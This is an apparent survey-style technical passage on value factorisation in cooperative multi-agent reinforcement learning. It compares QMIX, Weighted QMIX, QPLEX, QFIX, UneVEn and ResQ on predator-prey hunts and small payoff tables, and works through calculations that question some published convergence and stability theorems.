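This finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops. A fully connected graph has many, so the messages may never converge. The algorithm therefore shifts each message so that its values average zero, which often helps, and keeps the best joint action found in any round.

With all predators connected, every run solved the game at a penalty of 2 and came close to the best possible return. QTRAN also learned to hunt but needed more experience. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the predators only in a line, a ring or a star, some runs did well and others ended with a return of 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, the early captures happened to involve predators that weren't connected to each other.

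The coordination graph requires agents to communicate while they act. One round among eight fully connected predators takes 56 messages of six numbers each, and the agents need several rounds at every step. They must also share a summary of their histories to compute the payoff tables. VDN and QMIX need no communication after training, so the comparison favours the coordination graph. Böhmer and colleagues propose it for systems that allow communication or central control, such as power grids and automated factories.

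Communication can be valuable even without a penalty for acting alone. In another of their tasks, one predator could capture prey alone, but a coin flip at each step determined whether a capture earned 1 or −1. A marker in one corner of the grid showed the current result. Agents without communication could at best drive prey towards that corner, while connected agents could use what a teammate saw there. In the main game, a predator can always see a partner beside the same prey, so shared observations probably matter less.

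Sharing observations is also not enough by itself. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a related graph method on a similar game, again with eight predators and eight prey. The paper reports that this method did best overall, whereas a central network that simply joined all the agents' observations didn't learn to capture prey properly once there was a penalty. In a typical failure, all the predators crowded into a corner.

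### Weighted QMIX

Weighted QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, keeps decentralised execution. It trains two team values side by side:

- An unrestricted value, Q̂, has its own agent networks and a mixing network whose weights may be negative. It can represent any payoff table.
- A monotonic value, Q_tot, works as in QMIX and provides the utilities that the agents use to act.

Both learn from the same target,

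y = r + γ Q̂(h′, s′, a′),

where a′ combines the agents' favourite actions according to their utilities. The unrestricted value minimises the ordinary squared error. The monotonic value minimises w · (Q_tot − y)², where the weight w is either 1 or a smaller number α. A low weight makes errors on poor joint actions matter less, so the fit can be more accurate for good ones.

There are two weightings, central and optimistic. In its ideal form, the central weighting gives weight 1 to the best joint action and α to all others. Finding the best joint action would require searching through all of them, so the practical version gives weight 1 to the joint action the agents currently favour and to any joint action whose target is higher than Q̂'s estimate for that favourite. The optimistic weighting gives weight 1 whenever Q_tot is below the target and α otherwise. An underestimate gets the larger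 weight because the joint action might be the best one.

### A weighted fit by hand

Adding a third safe action, D, to the three-action table makes QMIX's equally weighted projection select the wrong joint action. The rewards are still 8, −12 and 0. Suppose (A, A) has weight 1 and the other 15 joint actions have weight 0.1.

If both agents rank A first, the fit can give (A, A) its true value of 8. The other cells share their average, −4.8. Six of them should be −12 and are off by 7.2, and nine should be 0 and are off by 4.8. The weighted error is

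0.1 × (6 × 7.2² + 9 × 4.8²) = 51.84.

If both rank A last, the cells with A must not be higher than the rest. The weighted average of those seven cells is (8 − 7.2)/1.6 = 0.5, slightly above the true value of the safe cells. The best this ranking allows is to give all 16 cells the same value, 0.32. The weighted error is then

7.68² + 0.6 × 12.32² + 0.9 × 0.32² ≈ 150.1.

The optimistic weighting gives different numbers because its weights depend on the fit. A shared value of −4.8 underestimates the safe cells, so they get full weight and pull that value up to −0.75.

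| Weights | Error with A first | Error with A last | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 518.4 | 342.9 | Safe |
| Central, α = 0.1 | 51.8 | 150.1 | (A, A) |
| Optimistic, α = 0.1 | 81.0 | 150.1 | (A, A) |

Under either weighting, no ranking in which the agents disagree about A, or place it between safe actions, fits better than the one with A first. The fitted values in most cells are still far from the true rewards, but the agents now choose correctly.

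Rashid and colleagues prove that, with either weighting, a small enough α always makes the fit rank the best joint action first. For a one-step game, the α their proof requires is the squared gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by the squared range of rewards and by the number of joint actions. This is 0.01 in the example and less than one in a million for eight agents with six actions each. They used 0.1 in the eight-predator game, so the proof doesn't cover their experimental success there.

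They attribute QMIX's failure in this game to poor trade-offs in what it represents. A calculation for two predators beside a prey suggests that the data is a more likely cause. With five actions each, a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, QMIX's best fit to evenly spread data ranks catching first and has an error of about 21, while any fit that doesn't rank catching first has an error of at least 84. Monotonic mixing could therefore handle this encounter if the agents saw joint catches often enough.

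Weighting can partly make up for the shortage of joint catches. With α at 0.1, a joint catch can count ten times as much as a failed attempt. But at the end of the exploration schedule, predators that avoid catching make about 200 lone attempts for every joint catch, so the weighting has to take effect earlier, while exploration is still high.

### Optimism in older learners

Independent learners had used similar optimism long before. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, uses a lower learning rate for disappointing results than for good ones. Dec-HDRQN uses the same rule. Setting the lower rate to zero prevents estimates from ever falling, as in distributed Q-learning, and making the two rates equal gives ordinary Q-learning.

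The effect on the original three-action table, with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 12, is large. The following values are the levels at which upward and downward corrections balance, when the lower rate is a fifth of the higher one:

| How often the partner plays A | A, ordinary | A, hysteretic | B or C, ordinary | B or C, hysteretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time in three | −5.3 | 2.3 | −4.0 | −1.1 |
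| One time in 60 | −11.7 | −10.4 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

Optimism is enough to make A the better choice against a random partner. It doesn't help much against a partner that has settled on B or C and explores with an epsilon of 0.05, because the agent then receives a penalty almost every time it tries A.

Lenient learners become less optimistic over time. They ignore many bad results while an action is new, and fewer as they try it more often. They can therefore disregard a partner's early mistakes and still reach realistic estimates later.

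Weighted QMIX applies the optimism to the team value. The learning algorithm has access to the whole joint action during training, so it can distinguish a failed lone attempt from a joint catch, which a hysteretic agent cannot. But the optimistic weighting compares Q_tot with a target from a single step, so it still gives lucky results too much weight when rewards are random. The unrestricted value uses no such weighting, which should keep these errors from spreading to earlier steps.

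### Results at a penalty of 2

Rashid and colleagues tested both versions on the eight-predator game in 2020. Both solved it faster than QTRAN did. QMIX failed again, as did QPLEX, which can represent any joint value consistent with IGM.

MADDPG and MASAC also failed. They train a separate policy for each agent, guided by a joint value estimate with no monotonicity constraint. An accurate estimate helps little if each agent improves its own policy while its partners avoid catching, because the team's reward falls by 2 when one agent tries to catch prey alone. This probably explains why they failed, though the experiment didn't test it.

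Weighted QMIX also needs both its unequal weights and its unrestricted value, and it failed when either was removed. *CURO* (2022), which proposes training on a curriculum of tasks, repeated the comparison with the same numbers of predators and prey, grid size and penalty. QMIX again earned no positive return, while Weighted QMIX and QMIX with the curriculum both learned to hunt.

### Exploring as a team: MAVEN

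If the main problem is a lack of joint catches in the data, better exploration might solve it. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, each agent deviates on its own and usually for a single step, so the agents will rarely carry out a plan that needs several of them to do something unusual for several steps.

MAVEN, by Mahajan and colleagues, draws a random variable at the start of each episode and shares it with all agents. Every agent's utilities depend on this variable, so the team sticks to one pattern of behaviour for the whole episode. An additional training term makes the patterns differ by rewarding behaviour from which a network can predict the variable's value. A separate policy learns which values lead to high returns.

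Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a 10-step matrix game for two agents. One joint first action limits the total reward to 10, while another makes 13 possible if the agents then follow the right sequence to the end. The median total over 20 runs was 13 for MAVEN and 10 for QMIX.

They also argue that more epsilon-greedy exploration can make QMIX less likely to find the best joint action. In their example, (A, A) gives a reward of 10.4, C gives 10 whatever the partner does, and A with B gives 0. With a partner that chooses at random, A averages 6.8. If the partner divides its other choices evenly between B and C, A averages more than C only when the partner plays A more than about 93% of the time. A team that has found (A, A) could therefore lose it by exploring too much. In the predator game, too little exploration is the more common danger, because agents that avoid catching prey rarely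 find out that a joint catch would succeed unless they explore.

### Practising on easier tasks: UneVEn

UneVEn, by Gupta and colleagues, produces joint catches by training agents on related tasks with different rewards. Agents soon learn to catch prey in a task with a small penalty. If they use that behaviour to explore the harder task, partners try to catch more often, which raises π and allows agents to tolerate a larger penalty.

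UneVEn learns many tasks at once by predicting the events that bring reward instead of the reward. For example, if a team expects two captures and ten failed attempts, its value in a task with a reward of 1 per capture and a penalty of p per failed attempt is 2 − 10p. The same predictions give a value for any p, so the agents can learn several tasks from the same experience. These predictions are called successor features, and UneVEn adds them across agents as VDN adds utilities.

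At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws six related tasks at random around the real one. Early in training, the agents choose most of their actions to suit the related tasks, and later they switch entirely to the real task. The spread of the related tasks is wide compared with the penalties in the experiments, so if failed attempts are one of the predicted events, more than two in five of these tasks would reward a failed attempt instead of penalising it. This would give the agents plenty of practice at catching prey.

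Gupta and colleagues used a harder hunt than Böhmer and colleagues did. Eight predators chased three prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and at least three predators had to try to catch the same prey at once to succeed. A capture earned a reward of 1, and an attempt by only one or two predators brought a penalty of between 0 and 0.016. Episodes could last up to 800 steps.

| Penalty | Methods that solved the game |
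|---|---|
| 0 | VDN, QMIX, MAVEN, QPLEX, Weighted QMIX, UneVEn |
| 0.004 | VDN, MAVEN, Weighted QMIX, UneVEn |
| 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016 | UneVEn |

These small penalties can matter because joint catches are much rarer when three predators are needed. If a predator's two partners act at random, both try to catch the prey only one time in 25. For three predators already beside a prey, the average reward favours catching as long as the penalty is below 1/15, or about 0.067. VDN failed at a penalty somewhere between 0.004 and 0.008, roughly a tenth of that limit. As in the eight-prey game, agents also try when they are alone, and a failed attempt doesn't end the episode, so they can incur the penalty many times.

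UneVEn did best when, at each step, it acted on the related task with the highest estimated value. Choosing a task at random for each episode also worked, but results varied more between runs at the highest penalty. A version that explored using only the real task failed at penalties of 0.012 and 0.016. All three versions represent the team value as a sum, so the difference came from exploration.

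UneVEn's agents could also adjust to a new penalty without further training. Gupta and colleagues trained teams with a penalty of 0.004 and tested them at 0.2 and 0.5. UneVEn still solved the game, with fewer than two failed attempts per episode. VDN, MAVEN and Weighted QMIX had learned the original task but did badly at the new penalties, because they had never needed to avoid failed attempts.

The method has a practical drawback, since the designer must know which events bring reward and how much each is worth. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents could learn this too, but they supplied it in their experiments.

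### The 2026 rerun

Tao and colleagues returned to the eight-predator game in 2026, with penalties of 0, 2 and 5. All methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, most earlier methods learned to avoid catching prey, and their returns fell towards 0. Weighted QMIX still did reasonably well at moderate penalties. The performance of ResQ, a 2022 method that adds a correction to a monotonic value, varied strongly during training. Tao and colleagues explain this by showing that ResQ's loss can have several equally good solutions, so a team may find the best joint action and then lose it.

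The paper's own multi-round method, which repeatedly searches for a joint action better than the last, had the highest return, and its agents still hunted at a penalty of 5. They receive the whole team's choice from the previous round before they decide, so, as with coordination graphs, they must share information while acting.

Raising the penalty from 2 to 5 makes the game harder because the agents' early experience then favours leaving the prey alone, even when they recognise from the start that a partner is present. At a penalty of 2, two predators that meet at a prey and act at random still get a better average reward from trying to catch it than from leaving it alone. At 5, trying is better only if the partner also tries at least a quarter of the time, and a random partner does so only about one time in five.

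## Mixing networks without the monotonicity limit

QTRAN and Weighted QMIX each keep an unrestricted team value alongside the restricted one that guides the agents. A more direct approach is to use a mixing network that can represent more functions, so that a single team value can match the payoffs and still let each agent choose alone. *QPLEX* (2020) introduced a network that can represent any team value consistent with IGM. Hu and colleagues remove this constraint altogether and rely on training to make the agents' choices agree with the team value.

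### How QPLEX covers every IGM function

QPLEX works with advantages. An agent's advantage for an action is the utility of that action minus the agent's highest utility:

Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − max Qᵢ(hᵢ, ·)

It is zero for the agent's favourite action and negative for the others. In simplified form, the team value is

Q_tot(h, a) = V(h) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), with every λᵢ > 0.

The full network also rescales each utility, using a positive weight and an offset that depend on all the agents' histories.

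If every agent takes its favourite action, the sum is zero and the team value is V(h). Any other joint action adds at least one negative term, which stays negative because its weight is positive. The agents' favourites therefore always form the best joint action according to Q_tot. Unlike QMIX's mixing weights, λᵢ depends on the joint action, so the same deviation by one agent can lower Q_tot a lot or a little depending on what its partner does.

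Baisero, Bhati and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that most of this machinery is unnecessary. A single positive weight per joint action is enough:

Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) · (A₁ + … + Aₙ) + b(h)

To prove this, take any team value that satisfies IGM and let b be its maximum. Let w be the joint action's value minus b, divided by the sum of advantages. Unless every agent takes a favourite action, both the difference and the sum are negative, so w is positive.

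On the three-action table with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B and C, and let b be 8.

| Joint action | Sum of advantages | Weight | Team value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0 | any | 8 |
| A with B or C | −1 | 20 | −12 |
| B or C for both agents | −2 | 4 | 0 |

The fit is exact, whereas QMIX's best fit to this table has a squared error of 288.

A network that can represent every IGM function still can't represent every payoff table. Ties between best joint actions, as in the penalty game, remain a problem because no utilities satisfy a strict reading of IGM there. Baisero and colleagues point out that the conditions published with QPLEX don't account for such ties, although the network itself handles them. Limited observation causes another gap. If only agent 2 can see which door hides a reward and only agent 1 can open one, agent 1's best action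 depends on something it can't see, and its utilities can't represent that dependence.

### Whether an exact representation is enough

In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) study an idealised algorithm that repeatedly computes the Q-learning targets and then finds the IGM function with the smallest squared error. They prove that it converges to the optimal values from any starting point, assuming that the data cover every joint action, each agent's observation reveals the state, and every fit is exact. On the three-action table, a single fit is enough to give the right answer.

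*QPLEX* also reports that a neural network trained on evenly spread data found the best joint action, both for the table above and for a harder version where the payoff for (B, B) and (C, C) is 6 instead of 0.

Training by gradient descent doesn't have the same guarantee, and Baisero and colleagues stress that IGM alone ensures neither convergence nor a good policy. Suppose that both agents currently favour B in the original game. Under IGM, (B, B) must then have the highest team value, although the payoff for (A, A) is 8 higher. With this ranking, the network fits the payoffs best by giving both joint actions a value very close to 4 and matching the other seven exactly. Its squared error is 32, while ranking A first would bring it to 0. Whether the agents ever switch to A depends on how these two errors change their utilities.

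An implementation detail turns out to matter here. Baisero and colleagues' preferred version writes the team value as

Q_tot = Σ Qᵢ + w · Σ Aᵢ + b, with w > −1,

which covers the same functions. When the algorithm computes an update, it treats the advantages in the middle term as constants, a device that QPLEX uses too. Errors then reach the utilities only through the plain sum. Baisero and colleagues found that this improved performance considerably but say that nobody fully understands why. They suspect that very large or very small weights otherwise distort the updates.

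The three-action table gives a case where their suspicion is right. If w and b have already adapted to agents that favour B, the prediction is 4 too low at (A, A) and 4 too high at (B, B).

- With the advantages held constant, the error at (A, A) raises both agents' utilities for A, and the error at (B, B) lowers both utilities for B. If this continues, A overtakes B.
- Without this device, A's utility affects the team value at (A, A) only through the factor w + 1, which has shrunk almost to zero to bring that value up to 4. The two errors now change only the utility of B, by equal and opposite amounts. Nothing moves, and the agents keep choosing B.

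Even if a mixing network can represent the payoffs exactly, the agents may still get stuck on the safe action, depending on how the network's errors propagate to their utilities.

The upward push on A's utility also depends on the data. Agents that favour B and explore with an epsilon of 0.05 play (A, A) 400 times less often than random agents do, so the push is much weaker. This may partly explain why QPLEX failed in the hunt with eight predators. Tao and colleagues also find that QPLEX has several suboptimal stable points in some games.

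### What Baisero and colleagues tested

Baisero and colleagues call their method QFIX because it repairs an existing mixing network. The existing network supplies the advantages, and a small additional network supplies w and b. Of the three versions they tested, one repairs VDN, one repairs QMIX, and one gives each agent its own weight, as QPLEX does.

Their main benchmark was SMACv2, a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which each unit is an agent and the unit types vary at random. They used nine scenarios, combining three races with teams of 5, 10 or 20 units, and trained each method five times per scenario. The repaired networks earned higher returns overall than plain VDN and QMIX, and matched or slightly beat QPLEX. Their results were also more stable than those of QPLEX, whose performance collapsed during training in some scenarios.

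The repaired version of VDN also had a smaller mixing network. In the largest Protoss battles it used 138,000 parameters, compared with 201,000 for QMIX and 882,000 for QPLEX. Enlarging QMIX's mixing network did not improve its results, so the gain from repairing QMIX doesn't come from having a larger network.

The gain is harder to credit to the wider range of functions. Baisero and colleagues computed w and b in these battles from the game state alone, without the agents' histories, to match common practice. They note that this version still satisfies IGM but can no longer represent every IGM function, and that the same is true of the QPLEX implementation they used. Something else about the structure may have helped, such as how the weights respond to the joint action.

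The ranking also depends on the measure. QPLEX had a higher average return than both QMIX and VDN but won a smaller share of battles than either. The repaired networks did well on both measures.

Baisero and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which agents share a kitchen and prepare dishes. Every agent sees the full state, so computing the weights from the state loses nothing. Over 20 runs in each of five kitchens, the repaired networks equalled or beat VDN, QMIX and independent learners, with the largest gains in the harder kitchens. The comparison did not include QPLEX. QMIX sometimes did worse than VDN. Baisero and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, because agents can finish a dish while acting fairly independently, even if good coordination makes them faster.

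None of these experiments includes a matrix game or a penalty for acting alone. They are good evidence that the simpler network can replace QPLEX in larger tasks, but they don't test whether agents trained with it learn to cooperate in a stag hunt.

### Removing the constraint

Hu and colleagues keep QMIX's architecture but let the mixing weights be positive or negative. Each agent still picks the action with its own highest utility, but these choices are no longer guaranteed to form the best joint action, even if the network fits the joint action values perfectly.

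In the three-action game with the prize raised from 8 to 12, suppose each agent gives A a utility of 0 and B and C a utility of 1, and the mixing network maps a total utility of 0 to 12, 1 to −12 and 2 to 0. The team value is then exactly right for all nine joint actions, but both agents choose B or C and earn 0. If A had a utility of 1 and B and C had 0, an equally exact fit would lead the agents to (A, A).

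Without IGM, the usual Q-learning target is also unreliable, because the agents' favourite actions may not give the highest team value at the next step. Hu and colleagues replace it with a SARSA-style target, which uses the joint action that the agents actually took next:

y = r + γ Q_tot(s′, a′)

They average such targets over several future steps. These targets have a drawback in a hunt with a penalty because they include the partners' exploratory mistakes. For larger tasks, they also add a curiosity bonus, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. With both additions, the unconstrained network beat QMIX on several StarCraft and football tasks, but removing the constraint without these additions did very badly on one StarCraft map.

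Their matrix games are simpler to interpret. An episode has one step, so the target is just the reward. One game is the three-action table with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0. The other has a less severe risk but a more attractive safe action:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

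C yields a reward of 10 whatever the partner does. A yields 12 if the partner also plays A, but 0 if the partner plays B. Mahajan and colleagues' exploration example has the same form, with a top reward of 10.4 instead of 12.

Earlier tests on such tables, including those of QTRAN and QPLEX, trained agents on uniformly random play. Hu and colleagues used epsilon-greedy exploration, so the data depended on what the agents had learned so far.

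| Game | Joint action | True reward | Free network | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, −12, 0 | (A, A) | 12 | 12.0 | −12.0 |
| | A with B or C | −12 | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| | B or C for both agents | 0 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 12 with a safe 10 | (A, A) | 12 | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| | A with B, or (B, B) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | C with A or B | 10 | 10.0 | 4.1 to 5.6 |
| | (C, C) | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Without the monotonicity limit, both agents assign their highest utility to A in both games. Agent 1's utilities for its three actions are 8.1, −4.3 and −4.3 in the game with penalties, and 6.2, −4.4 and 1.7 in the game with a safe payoff of 10. The team earns 12 in both games, while QMIX's agents earn 0 in the first and 10 in the second.

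Monotonic mixing explains only part of QMIX's result. In the game with penalties, QMIX's best fit to evenly spread data would rank A first, with a squared error of 288, compared with 461 for ranking A last. The learned value of −12 at (A, A) is what one would expect if the agents had long avoided A and so had hardly ever seen the prize. In the game with a safe 10, the constraint does favour the wrong action, because a fit that ranks C first can have an error as low as 3, while one that ranks A first has an error of at least 100. But QMIX also missed values it could have represented. A monotonic table can have 10 in all five cells that involve C, and QMIX learned values between 4.1 and 5.6 in four of them.

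The full results also cover QPLEX and QTRAN, which chose (A, A) in both games. QPLEX's values for other joint actions were far off, such as about −790 for a true reward of 10, and Hu and colleagues count this as a failure caused by monotonic constraints. But QPLEX can represent both payoff tables, and underestimating actions that the agents don't take doesn't lower the team's reward here. Three of the four methods therefore earned 12, and unlike QMIX, all three can represent the payoffs.

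### The stability theorem

Hu and colleagues report that, under uniform exploration, a mixing network without the monotonicity limit can reach an exact fit and still lead to the wrong choice. They offer a theorem about training near a perfect fit to explain why this didn't happen with epsilon-greedy exploration.

They replace epsilon-greedy with Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature τ, so an agent nearly always takes its favourite action. The loss weights each joint action's squared error by the probability μ that the agents take it:

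L = Σ μ(a) (y(a) − Q_tot(a))²

Here y(a) is the true reward. Gradient descent changes the utilities in the direction that lowers L fastest. Since μ depends on the utilities, it can lower L partly by changing how often each error counts.

Hu and colleagues then look at solutions with zero loss, where every prediction is exact. They claim that those with the right greedy joint action are stable. Those with the wrong one are supposed to be saddle points, from which the loss falls in at least one direction, so that a small disturbance would send training away from them. For a direction that moves one agent towards its part of the best joint action, they give the curvature of the loss as roughly

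−(2/τ) × (reward of the best joint action − reward of the current one),

which is negative.

This can't be right. L is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never below zero. A solution with zero loss is at the lowest possible value, and no direction leads further down. Changing the agents' probabilities makes no difference either, because it only changes the weights on errors that are all zero. Worked out directly, the curvature in a direction v is

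2 Σ μ(a) (change in Q_tot(a) per unit of v)²,

which can be zero or positive but never negative.

In the example with a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B and C, a small increase in agent 1's utility for A makes some predictions wrong. This raises the loss, so gradient descent reverses the increase in utility, and nothing in the process favours the reward of 12.

The paper's own proof that right solutions are stable leads to the same conclusion. It derives positive curvature from exact predictions and the mixing network's response to the utilities, without using the assumption that the greedy joint action is the best one. The proof therefore applies equally to wrong solutions, which contradicts the claim that they are saddles.

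The proof of instability has another problem for stag hunts in particular. The proof assumes that the reward rises when one agent switches to its part of the best joint action while its partner's action stays fixed. This assumption fails in both games that Hu and colleagues tested. The switch lowers the reward from 0 to −12 at (B, B) in the game with penalties, and leaves it at 10 at (C, C) in the other game. The assumption has to fail at every safe equilibrium, because by definition no agent gains there by switching alone.

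The theorem also describes a different training procedure from the one in the experiments. There, the algorithm draws steps from a replay buffer and doesn't differentiate through the agents' choice probabilities, so Tao and colleagues treat the greedy action as a fixed part of the loss. The result still doesn't hold under this procedure, because at an exact fit every stored step from a matrix game has zero error, and no batch changes the network, however the agents explore.

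### What else could explain the result

The network without the monotonicity limit found the payoff of 12 in both games, a result that doesn't depend on the theorem. An exact fit that selected the wrong actions would have trapped it, so it must have settled on the right ones earlier, while its predictions were still inaccurate.

The starting conditions may have helped in the game with penalties. With a prize of 12, A and the safe actions all average −4 against a random partner, so agents have no initial incentive to play safe, as they do with the original prize of 8. If one agent happens to play A slightly more than a third of the time, A becomes the better choice for its partner, and its advantage can grow. The starting conditions can't be the explanation in the game with a safe 10, where C averages 10 against a random partner and A only 7.3. But in that game an agent loses nothing by trying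 A while its partner plays C, so leaving the safe outcome is easier than in a true stag hunt.

Epsilon-greedy exploration could also correct some mistakes before the fit is exact. Suppose the agents favour a joint action whose reward the network overestimates. They take it often, so training soon lowers the estimate. If the team value rises with the utilities, this lowers the utilities of those actions, and the agents may switch to others. Uniform exploration lacks this correction because the agents try all joint actions equally often, whichever they favour. But without the monotonicity limit, the team value can also fall as a utility rises. Lowering the estimate would then raise the utility and reinforce the agents' mistake. Whether epsilon-greedy exploration helped would therefore depend on the mixing network's initialisation.

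The most direct test would start a free network at a wrong exact fit, such as the one with a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B and C, and train it with epsilon-greedy exploration. A small disturbance should be enough to make the agents leave B and C if Hu and colleagues' theorem holds, but they should stay if the calculation above is right.

A second experiment could show what decides the outcome in normal training. It would run the free network from many random starting points and record how often it reaches (A, A) and whether the team value rises or falls with each utility early on. Repeating this with prizes of 8 and 6, and with more safe actions, would show whether the method still works when the early averages are higher for the safe actions. Running QPLEX with the same exploration schedule would help separate the benefit of representing the payoffs from any benefit of leaving IGM out of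 the network.

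## Randomly generated games in which one deviation is costly

A mixing network without the monotonicity limit can keep a team on the wrong actions if it fits the payoffs exactly while the agents favour those actions. In April 2026, Tao and colleagues studied more generally which joint actions a team keeps once it favours them. They found that Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and ResQ can each settle on a poor joint action or fail to keep the best one. They designed a method that searches in several rounds and tested it on random games where few joint actions are rewarded and a single deviation greatly reduces the reward.

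### Stable points

The joint action that agents currently favour, their greedy joint action, affects what they learn next. Under epsilon-greedy exploration it determines which joint actions dominate the data. In Weighted QMIX it also determines which errors get full weight. Gradient descent doesn't take these effects into account, because it treats the data and the weights as fixed while it computes an update. Tao and colleagues therefore describe training as a repeated cycle:

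1. Take the current greedy joint action and work out the data and weights that follow from it.
2. Find the team value that fits best under those conditions.
3. Find the greedy joint action of the new fit, and start again.

A joint action is a stable point if the cycle can return it unchanged. It is strongly stable if every best fit returns it, and weakly stable if only some do.

*Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) contains an earlier form of this idea. It diagrams how the greedy joint action changes under additive and monotonic mixing, and calls a joint action that stays greedy a self-transition node. Its method tries to make the best joint action the only such node. Tao and colleagues object that this requires knowing the best joint action in advance, and that the approximations used instead can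 make worse joint actions stable too.

Here, a point is stable if it survives a complete refit, whereas stability in the theorem of Hu and colleagues concerns small changes to a network that already fits exactly.

Stable points can depend on exploration, so varying the exploration rate, epsilon, is a way to test the idea. In the eight-predator hunt with a penalty of 2, leaving the prey alone is a stable point for QMIX only when epsilon is small. QMIX learned to hunt when Tao and colleagues kept epsilon at 1 or lowered it over a million steps instead of 50,000. With a penalty of 5, it did not learn to hunt under either change.

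### How the greedy joint action moves under Weighted QMIX

Tao and colleagues illustrate the cycle with Weighted QMIX on a three-action table, using evenly spread data. The method gives full weight to the current greedy joint action and to any joint action with a higher payoff, and a reduced weight, α = 0.1, to all others.

| Greedy joint action before the fit | Joint actions with full weight | Greedy joint action after the fit |
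|---|---|---|
| (A, C) | All | (C, C) |
| (C, C) | (C, C) and any with a higher payoff | (A, A) |
| (A, A) | (A, A) and any with a higher payoff | (A, A) |

The team starts at a joint action so poor that every other joint action gets full weight, which makes the first fit the same as ordinary QMIX's. This fit moves the team to (C, C). Errors on joint actions worse than (C, C) then count for only a tenth as much. The next fit moves the team to (A, A), and a further fit leaves it there.

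### A best joint action that is not stable

Tao and colleagues report a payoff table in which the best joint action is not a stable point of Weighted QMIX for any weight α. This seems to contradict a theorem by Rashid and colleagues that there is always some α above zero for which the fitted team value has the same best joint action as the true payoffs.

A game with two actions per agent is enough to check:

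| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 4 | 3 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 3 |

B is agent 2's safe action because it yields 3 whatever agent 1 does. Suppose the agents favour (A, A), which has weight 1, while the other three joint actions have weight α. The data are evenly spread.

- If agent 2 ranks A above B, the top row can be exact. But monotonic mixing requires (B, A) to be at least as high as (B, B), and the best compromise gives both a value of 1.5. The weighted error is 4.5α.
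- If agent 2 ranks B above A, the bottom row can be exact. Now (A, B) must be at least as high as (A, A), and the best compromise gives both (4 + 3α)/(1 + α), which is just below 4 when α is small. The weighted error is α/(1 + α).

The second error is smaller for every α above zero, so agent 2 switches to B and the team earns 3 instead of 4. The optimistic weighting has the same problem here, with errors of 9α/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α).

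In the better fit, (A, A) and (A, B) tie for the highest team value. Each agent chooses by its own utilities rather than the team value, and agent 2's utility is higher for B, so it picks B. Tao and colleagues note that a team value can have more maxima than the agents' utilities do.

Rashid and colleagues overlook such ties in their proof. They treat any joint action with the highest team value as the one the agents choose. In one step, they raise the value of such a joint action to its true payoff and assume that the result is still monotonic. In the example, this would put (A, A) above (A, B) while (B, B) stays above (B, A), so agent 2's ranking would depend on agent 1's action. They later assume that if the agents don't choose the best joint action, its team value must be strictly lower than the chosen one's, which is also false in a tie.

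So the theorem is wrong as stated, and Tao and colleagues are right about what the agents do. The proof does show that, for a small enough α, the best joint action has the highest team value, possibly tied with others. The agents choose that action if there is no tie. Rashid and colleagues' proof that the idealised Weighted QMIX converges to an optimal policy relies on the theorem, so it also needs there to be no tie.

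The practical harm may be small, at least in this game. Once the agents favour (A, B), the practical version of the central weighting gives (A, A) full weight again because its payoff is higher. With α at 0.1, ranking A first then has an error of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for ranking B first, so Agent 2 returns to A and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

This cycle depends on evenly spread data. If the agents favour (A, A) and explore with epsilon-greedy, they reach (B, B) only when both explore at once. An error in the estimated value of (B, B) then adds little to the training loss, and (A, A) becomes stable once epsilon falls below about 0.22. Epsilon typically ends at 0.05, so the team would probably finish with the payoff of 4.

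### QPLEX and ResQ

Tao and colleagues give two payoff tables in which QPLEX has three stable points, only one of which is the best joint action, so it can settle on a worse one. Ordinary QMIX easily finds the best joint action in one of these tables, which shows that QPLEX's ability to represent a wider range of team values can make the outcome worse.

A team can also get stuck on the modified three-action table, where the reward is 8 for (A, A), 3 for (B, B), 5 for (C, C), −12 when only one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. If both agents favour C, QPLEX's best fit assigns a value of 6.5 to both (C, C) and (A, A), and the weights on the advantages at (A, A) shrink to zero. As on the original table, the error at (A, A) then never raises either agent's utility for A.

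Implementations that treat the advantages as constants avoid this problem, so a trained QPLEX team may not get stuck at some of the stable points that Tao and colleagues calculate.

ResQ has a different weakness. Its team value has two parts:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q_mon(h, a) + m(a) · Q_res(h, a), with Q_res ≤ 0

Q_mon is a monotonic value like QMIX's, and the agents act on its utilities. Q_res is a residual that can lower the team value but never raise it. The mask m(a) is 0 for the current greedy joint action and 1 for all others. Q_mon alone must therefore match the payoff at the greedy joint action. For every other joint action, it only has to be at least as high as the payoff, because the residual can remove any excess.

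This prevents a team from settling on a poor joint action. If the agents favour (C, C), the monotonic part should be 5 there. For them to keep favouring it, every other monotonic value must be 5 or less, so the value at (A, A) falls short of the payoff of 8. A fit with 5 at (C, C) and 9 everywhere else avoids this error after the residual lowers the values that are too high, and it moves the agents away from (C, C).

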